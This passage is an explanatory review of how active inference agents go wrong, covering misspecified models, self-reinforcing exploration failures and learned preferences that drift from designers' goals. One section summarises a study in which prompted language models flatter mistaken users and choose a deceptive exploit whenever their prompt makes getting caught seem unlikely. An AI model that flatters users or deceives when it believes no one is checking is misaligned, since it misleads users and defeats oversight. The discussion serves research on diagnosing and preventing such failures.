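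The opposite mistake makes an agent ignore good evidence. If the camera were right 95 per cent of the time and the robot believed its reports were random, the robot would compute an epistemic value of zero and have no reason to look. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares minimising ambiguity to searching for lost keys under a streetlight, where a person can at least see clearly. An active inference agent uses A to judge where it can see clearly. A also affects risk and pragmatic value whenever the agent has preferences about the observations. For example, if the robot overestimated how well parcels survive on a clear road, it would predict too many intact parcels even with a perfect B.

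Cooper and Velasquez measured how much such mistakes harm performance in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026), by giving agents a wrong figure for the accuracy of their observations. In the Tiger test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen for a reward of −1, and each sound indicates the correct door with probability 0.85. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. In Diagnosis, the agent must identify one of four conditions using two tests that are each right 80 per cent of the time. The hidden state never changes during an episode, so the only error is in A. The agents use rewards directly where other active inference agents would use a preference distribution.

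| Believed accuracy minus true accuracy | Success on Tiger | Success on Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 99.4% | 89.1% |
| −0.05 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 0 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| +0.05 | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| +0.10 | 97.2% | 89.0% |

In Tiger, overestimating accuracy by 0.05 does as much harm as overestimating it by 0.10. An agent that opens a door once one side leads by two sounds would be right 97.0 per cent of the time, after an average of 2.7 listens. If it waited for a lead of three, it would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, after 4.2 listens. These figures are close to the two levels in the table, so both errors probably make the agent stop at a lead of two when it should wait for three. With a believed accuracy of 0.95, the agent would be 99.7 per cent sure after two matching sounds, when it should be 97.0 per cent sure. It would also expect 0.495 nats of information from its first listen,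 compared with 0.270 under a correct A.

Cooper and Velasquez conclude that the agents tolerate moderate errors, and that epistemic value gives them some protection by keeping them gathering evidence. Their results support the first claim better on Tiger than on Diagnosis, where the failure rate rises from 2.6 to about 11 per cent. On Diagnosis, an underestimate of accuracy of 0.15 is also as harmful as an overestimate, although they write that underestimating accuracy does not drastically reduce success. The evidence that epistemic value protects the agents is weak. With a correct model, the expected free energy agent beats an agent that plans for reward alone by 8.4 percentage points on Diagnosis. When both overestimate accuracy by 0.10, the lead is only 1.1 points.

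### False inference in simulated patients

Researchers in computational psychiatry deliberately build agents with wrong beliefs. *Computational psychiatry*, an overview of the field, presents psychological disorders as false inference. In this view, a hallucination is a false positive, where the brain infers something that is not there, and neglect of part of one's surroundings is a false negative. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) traces hallucinations, delusions and several other symptoms to a single fault in precision, the confidence the brain places in its beliefs and sensations.

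*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* demonstrates this with a simulated agent that can speak or listen. The parameter ζ sets how reliable the agent takes its hearing to be, and is separate from γ, which governs the choice of policy. When ζ was lowered moderately, the agent became unsure whether it was hearing anything. When ζ was lowered further, the agent concluded that it was listening to a voice even though there was complete silence. It expected a voice because it had inferred that it was following a policy of listening, and it gave too little weight to the silence that would otherwise have corrected this expectation.

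Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues (2019), in *Hallucinations both in and out of context*, added a wrong B. Their agent sings "It's a small world after all!" with a partner that sings every second word in the normal order. The agent can always listen, always speak or alternate between the two. The researchers varied its trust in its hearing, which affects A, and its beliefs about word order, which are part of B.

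| | Correct word order in B | Wrong word order in B |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing trusted | No hallucination | No hallucination |
| Hearing distrusted | Hallucinated words that fit the song | Hallucinated words in a disordered sequence |

The distrust of hearing caused the hallucinations, and the wrong word order affected only their content. An agent that had wrong transition beliefs but trusted its hearing could correct itself whenever it heard a word. But this would correct only its beliefs about the present, and an agent that perceives every word correctly can still predict the next one wrongly. Similarly, the delivery robot could see that the road was blocked this morning and still use 0.9 for tomorrow.

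Benrimoh and colleagues gave the agent flat preferences, so only the value of information drove its choices. Pragmatic value was therefore the same for every policy, and its error was zero by the formula above. An auditor who inspected only the preference distribution could not tell a hallucinating agent from a healthy one. The fault would show up in A, where distrust flattens the probabilities. By definition, that raises the ambiguity of listening and lowers its epistemic value, even though the partner's singing is as clear as before. The researchers say they do not intend these particular errors as a literal account of schizophrenia.

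### Uncertainty about the parameters

So far the robot has treated the numbers in its tables as fixed. An agent can instead count what it has experienced and calculate the probabilities from those counts. Two robots might record after each trip whether the road was clear. One has counted 9 clear trips and 1 blocked trip on route 1, and the other 900 and 100. Both use 0.9 in B, so they get the same risk, ambiguity, epistemic value and pragmatic value.

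The two robots differ in how uncertain their estimates of 0.9 are. The standard deviation is about 0.09 for the first robot and 0.009 for the second. If G includes a novelty term, it measures the information that one more trip is expected to give about this probability, which is 0.042 nats for the first robot and 0.0005 for the second. These figures show an auditor that the first robot's 0.9 rests on little evidence. The original delivery robot keeps no counts, so it would not report any uncertainty about its parameters, and an auditor could easily mistake this for certainty.

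Low stated uncertainty is no evidence of accuracy, though. If the road is clear on 40 per cent of trips, both robots are wrong by 0.5, but the second is far more confident and will take longer to correct. If both drive route 1 repeatedly and find it clear at the true rate, the first robot's estimate falls to 0.6 after about 15 trips and the second's after about 1,500. The second robot might have collected all of its data before roadworks began, or a designer might have typed in the counts. A count records how much evidence the agent has credited to a parameter, not whether that evidence describes today's road. Counts also cover only the parameters that the model has, so they don't show whether the model could represent the truth at any setting. If it could not, the agent needs a different model, according to *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025).

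Stated uncertainty can also mislead by staying high. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) reports tests in which agents had to find a way to a goal without knowing what certain doors did. In one condition, the researchers froze the agents' transition beliefs (B) so that experience could not change them. One variant kept returning to the first door and never reached the goal, because its term for uncertainty about B stayed high however often it tried the door. Three other variants reached the goal in all 300 episodes without learning anything, because the action with the most uncertain result at every point on the map happened to be the next step of the correct route. An auditor who saw those successes might wrongly conclude that the agents knew what the doors did.

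Some models make the agent uncertain about its own confidence. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), the agent has a probability distribution over a single number that scales the reliability of all its cues, so it can represent the possibility that its senses are less reliable in general than it assumes. But the reliability of each cue relative to the others is fixed. The agent therefore can't represent the possibility that one cue is broken while the rest work, and its stated uncertainty doesn't include it.

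An agent can also estimate the reliability of its senses from experience, but the estimate then depends on what it already believes. *Precision and False Perceptual Inference* (Parr, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2018) simulated an agent that looks around a visual scene and updates its confidence in its vision. When its prior beliefs were strong, data that agreed with them raised that confidence and data that conflicted with them lowered it. Weaker priors led to much smaller changes. If a robot estimated its camera's reliability this way and already strongly believed that route 2 was clear, it would trust a broken camera more each time the camera reported "clear". The ambiguity it computed for the camera would fall even though the camera had not improved.

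## Learned models that stay wrong

An agent that keeps learning may still never correct its tables, so its breakdown of expected free energy can match the calculation without being true of the world. This can happen because the model has no variable for something that affects the outcome, or because the agent learns only from the situations its own actions lead it into.

### Variables that the model lacks

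Suppose part of route 1 lies in shade and ices over on 30 per cent of mornings. When the road is clear, a parcel arrives intact with probability 0.95 if there is no ice, as before, but only 0.45 if there is. Route 2 never freezes. Route 1 therefore delivers 87.5 per cent of parcels intact on ice-free mornings, 42.5 per cent on icy mornings and 74 per cent overall, compared with 65 per cent on route 2. A robot that could recognise ice would switch to route 2 on icy mornings.

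The delivery robot cannot do this. Its model has only clear and blocked roads, and no term of G can include a variable that the model lacks. The extra damage still changes whichever numbers the robot can learn. If it sees the state of the road after each trip and learns A, it lowers the probability of an intact parcel on a clear road to 0.80 and treats the effect of the ice as noise. If its A is fixed and it sees only the parcels, it attributes the extra damage to blocked roads, and the probability of a clear road that best fits the parcels is 0.72.

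| Route 1 | Before the ice | After learning A | After learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clear road | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Probability of an intact parcel on a clear road | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Predicted probability of an intact parcel | 0.875 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Risk | 0.003 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Ambiguity | 0.229 | 0.500 | 0.283 |

Both robots predict the overall damage rate correctly, so an auditor who compared their predictions with a year of deliveries on route 1 would find no error. But one robot's breakdown suggests that parcels often get damaged on clear roads for no particular reason, and the other's suggests that the road is blocked on 28 per cent of trips, when the true figure is 10 per cent. On any given morning, the prediction of 0.74 is either too low or much too high.

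### Misspecification and the best-fitting parameters

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, define misspecification formally and use it to explain why language models flatter and deceive. Their definition compares the true process with everything the model could represent. For an agent that takes each action a with frequency f(a), the mismatch at parameters θ is

D(θ) = Σₐ f(a) KL[ p*(o|a) ‖ p(o|a, θ) ]

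where p*(o|a) is the true probability of outcome o after action a, and p(o|a, θ) is the model's probability. The best-fitting parameters for a given behaviour are those that make D as small as possible, and in this theory a learner with enough data ends up believing in them. The model is misspecified if even the best setting leaves D above zero when the agent uses all its actions.

Xu and colleagues also give a simpler test that checks one action at a time. A misspecified model can pass this test, because one setting may fit the first action and a different setting the second, while no setting fits both. The robot that learns A has this problem. When the road is clear, 80 per cent of parcels arrive intact on route 1 and 95 per cent on route 2, but A has only one entry for clear roads. If the robot drives both routes equally often, the best fit is 0.86, which is wrong for both, and D is about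 0.019 nats per trip. The best fit is 0.80 if it drives only route 1 and 0.95 if it drives only route 2. More data would bring the robot closer to the best fit for its own behaviour, but no closer to the true rates for both routes.

The robot that learns B, by contrast, assigns probabilities of 0.72 and 0.6 to a clear road on the two routes. These reproduce the damage rate on each route exactly, so the mismatch D is zero. If the robot observes only parcels and the ice comes and goes at random, its model is not misspecified by this definition, but its breakdown is still wrong about how often the road is blocked. A mismatch of zero means that the model predicts the robot's observations, not that its hidden variables represent what their labels suggest.

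### Actions that produce their own evidence

Suppose workers repair route 2, so that it is clear on 95 per cent of trips, but the robot still believes the figure is 60 per cent. There is no ice. Route 1 is better by the robot's figures, and if the robot always takes the route with the lower G, it never drives route 2 again. Route 2 then has a frequency of zero in D, so every belief about it fits the data equally well, including the false one. The model could represent the true figure and would learn it from enough trips on route 2. A robot that sampled its routes at a low precision would make some of those trips by chance.

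In 2016, the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept for such situations. If an agent always takes the same action, some parameters of its model will fit the resulting data best. The action is an equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief confined to those parameters, because the agent's experience then gives it no reason to change. Always taking route 1 meets this condition.

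With a misspecified model, an agent can get stuck even if every observation bears on the belief that is wrong. Xu and colleagues describe an assistant that can either agree with a user who is mistaken or correct the user. Its model has a single parameter θ. It expects approval with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects, so it cannot represent users who like both replies. If it agrees a share f of the time, its best-fitting parameter is

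θ* = f × p(agree) + (1 − f) × (1 − p(correct))

where p(agree) and p(correct) are the true approval rates. Suppose they are 0.6 and 0.8. An assistant that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6. It therefore expects only 0.4 for a correction and goes on agreeing. An assistant that always corrects arrives at θ = 0.2, expects 0.8 for a correction and goes on correcting. Both behaviours are equilibria, although correcting earns more approval. If the true rates were 0.3 and 0.4, neither would be. Each reply would make the other look better, and the assistant would alternate between them.

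Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only behaviour that can persist in this model if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. If the assistant's model were correct, users would only have to approve of corrections more often than agreements.

The assistant that always agrees predicts 0.6 for agreeing and gets 0.6, but it is wrong about the correction it never tries. Similarly, the robot's figures are accurate for route 1 but not for route 2. An auditor who checked only the chosen plan against the record would pass both agents. However, the explanation of a choice depends on how the chosen plan compares with the rejected ones, and both agents get that comparison wrong.

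A novelty term in G can help the robot by giving it a reason to return to route 2 if it has driven that route only a few times. The same term would not help the assistant, because θ is the only parameter it can learn about, and agreeing and correcting are equally informative about θ, so their novelty values always cancel out.

### The test on prompted language models

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six language models, which they count as six families: two Qwen models, two GPT models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first experiment, a user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose to agree or to correct, then received a score of 0 or 1. The researchers varied the probability of scoring 1 for each choice over a 10-by-10 grid and ran 50 steps at each point, with ten random seeds. The prompt told the model to maximise user satisfaction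 and listed its last ten choices and scores.

In all six models, the median rate of agreement was near zero when corrections usually scored and agreement usually did not. When both replies usually scored, the results varied widely between runs, and models often got stuck on agreeing. Models switched between replies most often when both usually failed. This matches the theory, but a simpler rule that needs no mistaken belief about what users like would produce much of the same pattern: repeat a reply after a 1 and switch after a 0. An agent following this rule would switch on three steps out of four if each reply scored a quarter of the time, and would mostly repeat itself if both usually scored. The researchers assumed that training makes the models confuse satisfaction with agreement, and the scores alone cannot confirm this.

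The second experiment set the beliefs directly. A model could take a safe action worth 10 points or attempt a deceptive exploit, which earned 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if the model got caught. Deception has a higher expected score than the safe action only if the probability of getting caught is below 0.45. The researchers varied the true probability from 0 to 1 and used three system prompts, each meant to restrict what the model could believe.

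| Belief that the prompt simulated | Result |
|---|---|
| Getting caught has a probability of at most 0.1 | Deception on nearly every step, even when the model almost always got caught |
| Getting caught has a probability of at least 0.9 | Almost no deception, even when the model never got caught |
| Getting caught has a probability between 0.1 and 0.6 | Intermediate rates that fell as the true probability rose, often without reaching zero |

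In the theory, an agent that cannot assign a probability above 0.1 stays at 0.1 whatever it observes, because that is the permitted value closest to the truth. If the true probability were 0.9, the remaining mismatch would be 1.76 nats per attempt. But a language model that keeps attacking after reading that attacks hardly ever fail may simply be following its prompt. The researchers did not change the model's weights, and they treated the growing list of scores as a stand-in for Bayesian updating.

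The experiments therefore apply to active inference agents mainly by analogy. The language models did not compute G or have separate tables for beliefs and preferences, so there was no breakdown to check. The mathematics applies more directly. For instance, if a designer sets the probability of a hidden state to exactly zero in B, Bayes' rule will give that state zero probability after every observation, however well the state would explain the data.

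Xu and colleagues propose using such limits for safety, by building agents that cannot believe deception is safe. An auditor would then see an acceptable choice made for a false reason, because the agent would report a high risk of getting caught even where nobody was checking.

### Exploration strategies in a simulated bacterium

The clearest evidence on agents that do choose by expected free energy comes from *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020), which simulates a bacterium looking for the source of a chemical. The bacterium observes only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing, and it prefers a rise. It can run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. Its model has two hidden states, for a rising and a falling concentration, and a fixed A. The agent has to learn B, which describes how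 running and tumbling change the state.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing actions during learning, learning 300 models with each. Afterwards, every agent started 400 units from the source and chose its actions by expected free energy for 1,000 steps without further learning, so any difference in performance came from the models. An agent failed if it did not get more than 50 units closer to it.

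| Strategy during learning | What guided the choice | Failures after 4,000 learning steps | Accuracy of the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | Pragmatic value and novelty | None | Lower than with novelty alone or random actions |
| Goal-directed | Pragmatic value | 36% | Lowest |
| Information-seeking | Novelty | None | Highest |
| Random | Nothing | None | As high as with novelty alone |

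Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not change the results. Tschantz and colleagues call the failure a bad bootstrap, in which a poor early model leads to poor actions, which produce the data that keep the model poor. One failed agent they examined tumbled all the time, even when it was facing the source. It believed that tumbling was more likely than running to lead to a rising concentration, and since it never ran, it never saw evidence against this. A breakdown of its expected free energy would have shown a higher pragmatic value for tumbling at every step, which would have accurately reflected the agent's model but been wrong about the environment.

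They then let an agent with this faulty model keep learning with the full expected free energy. It tumbled for about 900 steps. As it learned what tumbling does, the novelty of tumbling fell while the novelty of running did not change, and eventually running had the better score. The agent then ran and discovered that running towards the source keeps the concentration rising, so its pragmatic value for running rose sharply. An auditor who checked after 500 steps would have found the false belief still guiding the agent's actions, but could have seen from the gap in novelty that the agent knew less about running than about tumbling.

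Exploration fixed the bad bootstrap but did not make the whole model accurate. Agents that used expected free energy learned to reach the source in fewer steps than the others, but their models were significantly less accurate than those of agents that only explored. The agents using expected free energy spent most of their time running up the gradient and learned little about anything else. Tschantz and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because an agent with limited experience learns what it needs for its goals. An auditor, however, can't rely equally on every part of such a model. The goal-directed agents had the least accurate models overall but made the smallest errors when predicting the results of their own choices, the same combination as in the assistant that always agrees.

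The measure of accuracy is limited too, because it cannot detect missing variables. It compares each learned model with one that has the same two states and unlimited data, and neither model contains the real environment's positions, directions and concentrations.

An epistemic drive also doesn't guarantee that an agent will correct a poor model. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) describes an agent that has to learn its A before it can use a cue to find a reward. A comparison agent without the epistemic drive never learned to seek out the cue. The agent with the drive usually did, but it could still get stuck from some starting values.

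### A deep agent that moved only down

Deep active inference replaces the tables with neural networks, which lets an agent work from images. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built such an agent step by step in *Deconstructing deep active inference*. An encoder network infers a hidden state from an image, a transition network predicts the next state for each action, and a critic network estimates G. The agent had to move shapes up, down, left or right within an image, taking squares to the bottom left corner and ellipses and hearts to the bottom right. The researchers trained each version for 500,000 steps.

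They tried five formulas for G and three rules for selecting actions. The only formula that ever solved the task was the one that contained reward alone. The agent with the version they had derived from the theory almost always moved down. For the next time step, that version is

G(a) ≈ KL[ predicted next state ‖ next state inferred from the image ] − ψr

where r is the reward and ψ sets its weight. Champion and colleagues label the divergence epistemic value. In the exact formula for G, the agent subtracts the expected change in its beliefs, so it favours actions that will teach it something. In this estimate the agent adds a divergence between prediction and inference, so it favours actions whose results it can already predict. The change comes from the approximation, which replaces the beliefs that would follow each possible outcome with a single belief about the next state.

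Moving down then reinforced itself, because the more often the agent did it, the better its networks predicted the result and the smaller the divergence became. The researchers found that the transition network's predictions were confident for the action down and very uncertain for the other three, which suggests that it had too little data on them. Reward did not correct this behavior. Always moving down earns zero on average, since the shape is equally likely to be on the good or the bad side, while an agent that never crosses the bottom edge runs out of time and loses a point.

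An auditor of this agent would have seen a small divergence for the action "down", larger ones for the other actions and no reward worth pursuing elsewhere. These figures would have matched the calculation, but the label "epistemic value" would have suggested that the agent was choosing in order to learn, when the term was keeping it from learning. In the bacterium example, the epistemic term was novelty, and it freed the agent from a false belief. The name is the same in both papers, so the auditor has to look at the formula to tell which term was used.

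A further test supports this diagnosis. Champion and colleagues trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added the divergence to the objective. Adding even 1 per cent of it cut the reward drastically. However, correcting the sign may not be enough. One of the other formulas did reward a drop in uncertainty, but it also failed, and under one of the selection rules its training broke down numerically. The researchers leave open which formula is right for deep agents.

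They also identify a problem that arises when an agent's updated belief is not computed from its prediction. A tabular model gets its belief after an observation by applying Bayes' rule to the prediction, but a deep agent gets the prediction and the belief from two separately trained networks, which may disagree. Using small tables, they showed that this mismatch can turn an incentive to explore into an incentive not to. The delivery robot's epistemic value for route 1 was 0.148 nats. If the robot still predicted a clear road with probability 0.9 but computed its later beliefs from a prior of 0.5, the same formula would give −0.006 nats, even though the parcel would reveal just as much about the road.

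Even the agent that solved the task had a poor model. Its networks generated worse image sequences than those of an agent that had moved at random throughout, presumably because it had seen less varied data.

### Whether learned components have meanings a reader can check

A designer named the hidden states of the delivery robot and the bacterium before either agent learned anything. A deep agent learns its own hidden states, which have no names. In their survey of deep active inference, *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent's internal states need not correspond to states of the environment, and that different agents may organise them differently. An auditor who works out what a number represents in one agent therefore can't assume that it represents the same thing in another.

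A reader can still find out what such a model predicts by sampling from it. Ueltzhöffer (2017), in *Deep Active Inference*, trained a deep agent to drive a car up a hill and proposed using samples from its learned model to understand the agent's beliefs about the environment. Champion and colleagues similarly generated image sequences and could see that one of their agents had trouble with heart shapes. Such samples expose bad predictions, but they don't show which internal variable represents shape and which represents position.

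Other agents learn the structure of a model as well as its parameter values. *Structure learning enhances concept formation in synthetic Active Inference agents* uses Bayesian model reduction, a method that calculates whether a model would have more evidence if a parameter were removed, without training it again. Tschantz and colleagues applied the method to the bacterium and found that it could remove the most parameters from agents that had learned with expected free energy. A smaller model is easier to read, but reduction can only remove parts of a model, so it could never give the delivery robot a variable for ice. It may also remove a possibility because the agent's own behaviour rarely produced it, and the auditor can then no longer see what the agent expects from plans it seldom tries.

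AXIOM, an agent that Heins and colleagues presented in 2025, can also add to its model. It learns simple video games by representing the screen as a set of objects, adds components when the existing ones do not explain what it sees, and uses model reduction to merge redundant ones. An auditor can easily check an object by comparing its position in the model with its position on the screen. A component that describes a way of moving or a kind of interaction is harder to interpret, because the auditor has to work out what it represents by looking at when it becomes active.

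Adding components also depends on evidence that the old model cannot explain. Suppose the delivery robot could split its "clear" state in two. It would have no reason to if it carried one parcel per trip and ice came and went at random, because a single damage rate of 20 per cent on clear roads would fit the data perfectly. If it carried two parcels per trip, a robot with one state for clear roads would expect to lose both on 4 per cent of clear trips along route 1, but it would actually lose both on about 9 per cent. That excess could justify a second clear-road state in which fewer than half of the parcels survive. The auditor might call this state "ice", but a careless loader who worked on 30 per cent of mornings would produce the same pattern. The auditor would need temperature records or the staff rota to tell the two apart.

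## Where learned preferences come from and what they record

So far a designer has chosen the delivery robot's preferences of 0.9 and 0.1, which makes them evidence of what the designer wanted. Other agents learn their preference distribution. Mazzaglia and colleagues describe agents that learn it from their own experience or from an expert's demonstrations, and explain how to convert an existing reward signal into preferences. A learned distribution looks like one written by hand and enters G in the same way, but its numbers summarise data. What they are evidence of depends on whether the data came from the agent's history, the expert's behaviour or the reward signal.

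Designers have good reasons to let an agent learn its preferences. Sajid and colleagues mention preferences that change over time, outcomes that the designer cannot tell apart, and settings that the designer does not know well. They also note that reward functions are hard to write, and ask whether an agent that controls a thermostat should earn reward for turning on the heating only in winter. Preferences learned from experience are also achievable, since the agent has already reached the preferred outcomes. The practice is not yet common. Torresan and colleagues write that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how an agent's preferences should be specified and, citing two exceptions, that active inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do.

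### Counting what the agent has experienced

An agent with a finite set of outcomes can learn its preferences by counting. It keeps a positive number c(o) for each outcome o. After an episode in which o occurred n(o) times, it updates that number:

c(o) ← c(o) + α n(o)

The learning rate α sets how much each experience adds. The preference for an outcome is then its share of the total:

C(o) = c(o) / Σ c(o′)

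where the sum runs over all outcomes. Together, the counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible preference distributions. An agent can learn its transition table B by the same arithmetic, but the result means something different. If the road doesn't change, more trips bring the estimate in B closer to the true rate at which it is clear. C has no true rate to approach, and the rule simply moves the agent's target towards whatever has happened to it.

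Suppose the designer stores the delivery robot's preferences as counts of 9 for an intact parcel and 1 for a damaged one, with α = 1. As in the earlier example, the robot keeps taking route 1 because it believes the road is clear on 90 per cent of trips, when it is actually clear on 40 per cent. After 50 trips, half of which damage the parcel, the counts are 34 and 26 and the preferences are 0.567 and 0.433. An engineer then corrects the robot's beliefs about the road.

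| With correct beliefs | Designer's preferences | Learned preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on route 1 | 0.511 | 0.009 |
| Risk on route 2 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| Ambiguity on route 1 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Ambiguity on route 2 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| G for route 1 | 0.890 | 0.389 |
| G for route 2 | 0.546 | 0.334 |

Route 1 still damages half of its parcels, but the change in preferences has cut its risk to 0.009 nats, from 0.511 under the designer's preferences. Its risk is now slightly lower than that of route 2, where 65 per cent of parcels arrive intact. G is still lower for route 2, but by only 0.055 nats instead of 0.344, and all of that advantage comes from ambiguity. With a precision γ of 16, the probability of choosing the better route drops from above 0.99 to 0.71.

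The false belief about the road caused this, and correcting the belief did not reverse it. The counts record that 25 parcels arrived damaged, but not that the robot was on route 1 only because of a mistake. If it had made those 50 trips on route 2, its preference for an intact parcel would have been about 0.69.

The designer still influences the result through the learning rate and the size of the starting counts. If the designer had stored the same preferences as counts of 900 and 100, the 50 trips would have lowered the preference for an intact parcel only to 0.881. With starting counts of 9 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it would have fallen to 0.767. An auditor needs a separate record of the starting counts, because a count of 34 doesn't show that 9 of it came from the designer.

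If the robot stayed on route 1 indefinitely, its preferences would approach 0.5 and 0.5, and its risk there would approach zero. At any other damage rate, its preferences would approach the new outcome probabilities, and its risk would still approach zero. For an agent that learns its preferences this way and has accurate beliefs, a low risk may show only that a policy produces the results the agent is used to.

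### Agents that learned to prefer holes

The delivery robot started with its designer's preferences, but Sajid and colleagues gave their agent none in a version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment. The agent moves around a three-by-three grid. One of two squares holds a Frisbee and the other is a hole, and an agent that enters either stays there. It observes its position and a score, which is positive at the Frisbee, negative in the hole and neutral elsewhere. The researchers started every preference count at 1, so the agent had no preference among the scores, and let only the preferences change over ten simulations.

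Some agents fell into the hole early, kept ending up there and learned to prefer it. Others kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. Each agent learned separate preferences for each time step, and by the fourth step it had a strict preference for the hole or the Frisbee. The researchers describe the hole-seeking agent as concluding that it is "the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes".

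The breakdown would look equally good for either agent. With three possible scores and a learning rate of 1, ten falls raise the preference for the hole's score at that time step to 11/13, or 0.85. The risk at that step is then 0.17 nats for a plan certain to end in the hole and 2.56 nats for a plan certain to end at the Frisbee. An agent that had reached the Frisbee ten times would have these two figures swapped.

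A simpler case shows how much learned preferences can depend on early luck. Suppose an agent can choose between two plans, each certain to produce a different outcome, and starts with a count of 1 for each outcome. G for each plan is then −ln C(o). With γ and α both equal to 1, the agent chooses each plan with a probability equal to its outcome's share of the counts, and each choice adds to that outcome's count. This process is known as a Pólya urn. The shares eventually settle, but an outcome's final share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If γ is above 1, the agent eventually produces only one of the outcomes. Two agents with identical designs could therefore end up with opposite preferences only because their first few choices differed.

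Exploration did not prevent this on the frozen lake. In another ten simulations, the agent learned its observation table A along with its preferences, so at first it sought out unvisited squares. After five trials it went straight to the hole. When the researchers let it learn only A, it kept exploring along new paths.

Sajid and colleagues count an agent as successful if it learns a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it, even if the behaviour minimises reward. They acknowledge that the agent's preferences might conflict with the environment's reward, and that when the designer has a reward in mind, it is "clearly undesirable for agents to develop ulterior motives". The hole-seeking agent therefore meets their definition of success, even though a designer who had the environment's reward in mind would consider it a failure.

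### Pepper and the agents that watched walls

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) then moved from tables to neural networks in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, which presents Pepper, a method for learning preferences without any reward. The agent first learns a model of its environment from images. The researchers then freeze the model's weights, so that only the preference counts can change. During each episode, the agent acts to minimise expected free energy and records what happens. When the episode ends, it updates the counts, which guide its actions in the next episode.

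All counts start at 1. The agent can learn either state preferences, which cover the hidden states of the learned model, or reward preferences, which cover the types of tile in the environment. The agent can tell these types apart, although no tile gives a reward.

The main experiment used a frozen lake of 16 by 16 tiles with an extra sub-goal tile. The researchers ran ten agents, each with a different random seed, for 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map either stayed fixed or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps, which they label 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent volatility. They measured exploration by the Hausdorff distance, which is how far the path from one episode gets from the path of another at its farthest point. The distance is low when an agent repeats itself.

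On a map that never changed, agents with state preferences stayed within a small patch of the lake and became more and more confident that they preferred it. They explored most at 50 per cent volatility, when they took long paths away from their starting points. At 100 per cent, they explored less. They had learned to prefer two locations and went to whichever was closer to where they started, however the map changed.

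Sajid, Tigas and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to Pepper, because the model was frozen. But the differences from the constant map could have other causes. Agents on the constant map began every episode in the same place, while agents on changing maps began in different places, which would make their paths differ even if their preferences were the same. Agents without preference learning also changed their behaviour as the map became more volatile. Neither point explains the drop in exploration at 100 per cent, so that drop is better evidence that the learned preferences had an effect.

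The reward preferences mostly recorded how common each tile was. Neutral tiles covered much of the map, so their counts grew fastest and most agents came to prefer them, although some preferred the sub-goal. These preferences hardly differed between constant and changing maps.

The second environment, TileWorld, was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and a floor of red and green tiles that changed every ten steps. With both kinds of preference learning, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, and an agent that started an episode beside a wall would stay there. The researchers attribute this to the fast growth of the counts for grey walls, the small number of states and a model that could predict what came next. The paper lists three agents in its settings but ten in a figure caption, so it is unclear how many showed this behaviour. No designer had specified the preference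 for walls, and it is mainly evidence of what the agents often saw.

### Reading a preference that Pepper has learned

State preferences are particularly hard to interpret because a deep agent's hidden states have no names. In one example on the constant map, an agent learned to prefer category 25 out of 64. To interpret that preference, an auditor would have to find out where on the lake the agent tends to be when it is in that state.

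The counts for states also depend on the model. According to the published pseudocode, the agent adds to the count of the state its model predicts before taking in the current image. If the model predicts badly, the agent can learn to prefer states it was never in. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues warn that without a suitable model, the learned preferences "might be misaligned with the observations". Freezing the model prevents later experience from correcting this.

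The preferences in use may change from one decision to the next. The main text describes drawing them at random from the Dirichlet distribution instead of using its average. If the delivery robot did this with counts of 9 and 1, its preference for an intact parcel would vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Its risk figure could then differ between two identical trips, even though it had learned nothing in between. To reproduce the breakdown for a decision, an auditor would need the value drawn for that decision.

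In an additional test with five agents, the researchers removed old preferences so that only the last five episodes counted. One agent on a constant map slowly lost its preference for category 24 and acquired one for category 11. Agents with this shorter memory explored more consistently. Forgetting would help the delivery robot lose preferences it acquired on a bad road, but it would also erase the designer's starting counts.

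The Pepper paper warns in its introduction that an agent without immediate rewards can acquire preferences and habits that "may be at odds with objective goals", such as kleptomania. Under limitations, it says that giving up the reward function means giving up control over the agent's behaviour, because the designer loses the only clear way to tell the agent what to do. It advises against using Pepper where such control is necessary, as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone establishes precise preferences under supervision. The same advice would apply to a delivery robot. Pepper suits an agent that has no assigned task and needs to find a stable way of behaving in an unfamiliar environment.

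### How preferences limit what there is to count

An agent's preferences limit what it learns about its environment, as with the simulated bacterium. Torresan and colleagues found the same when a designer fixed the preferences in advance. They gave four types of agent the same goal in a grid of nine squares and trained ten of each type for 200 episodes. One type strongly preferred a particular square at each time step, and these squares marked out a path. All ten of these agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards and kept to one of the six shortest routes. Agents that preferred only the final square made more mistakes but eventually found all six routes and learned more about how actions change the state.

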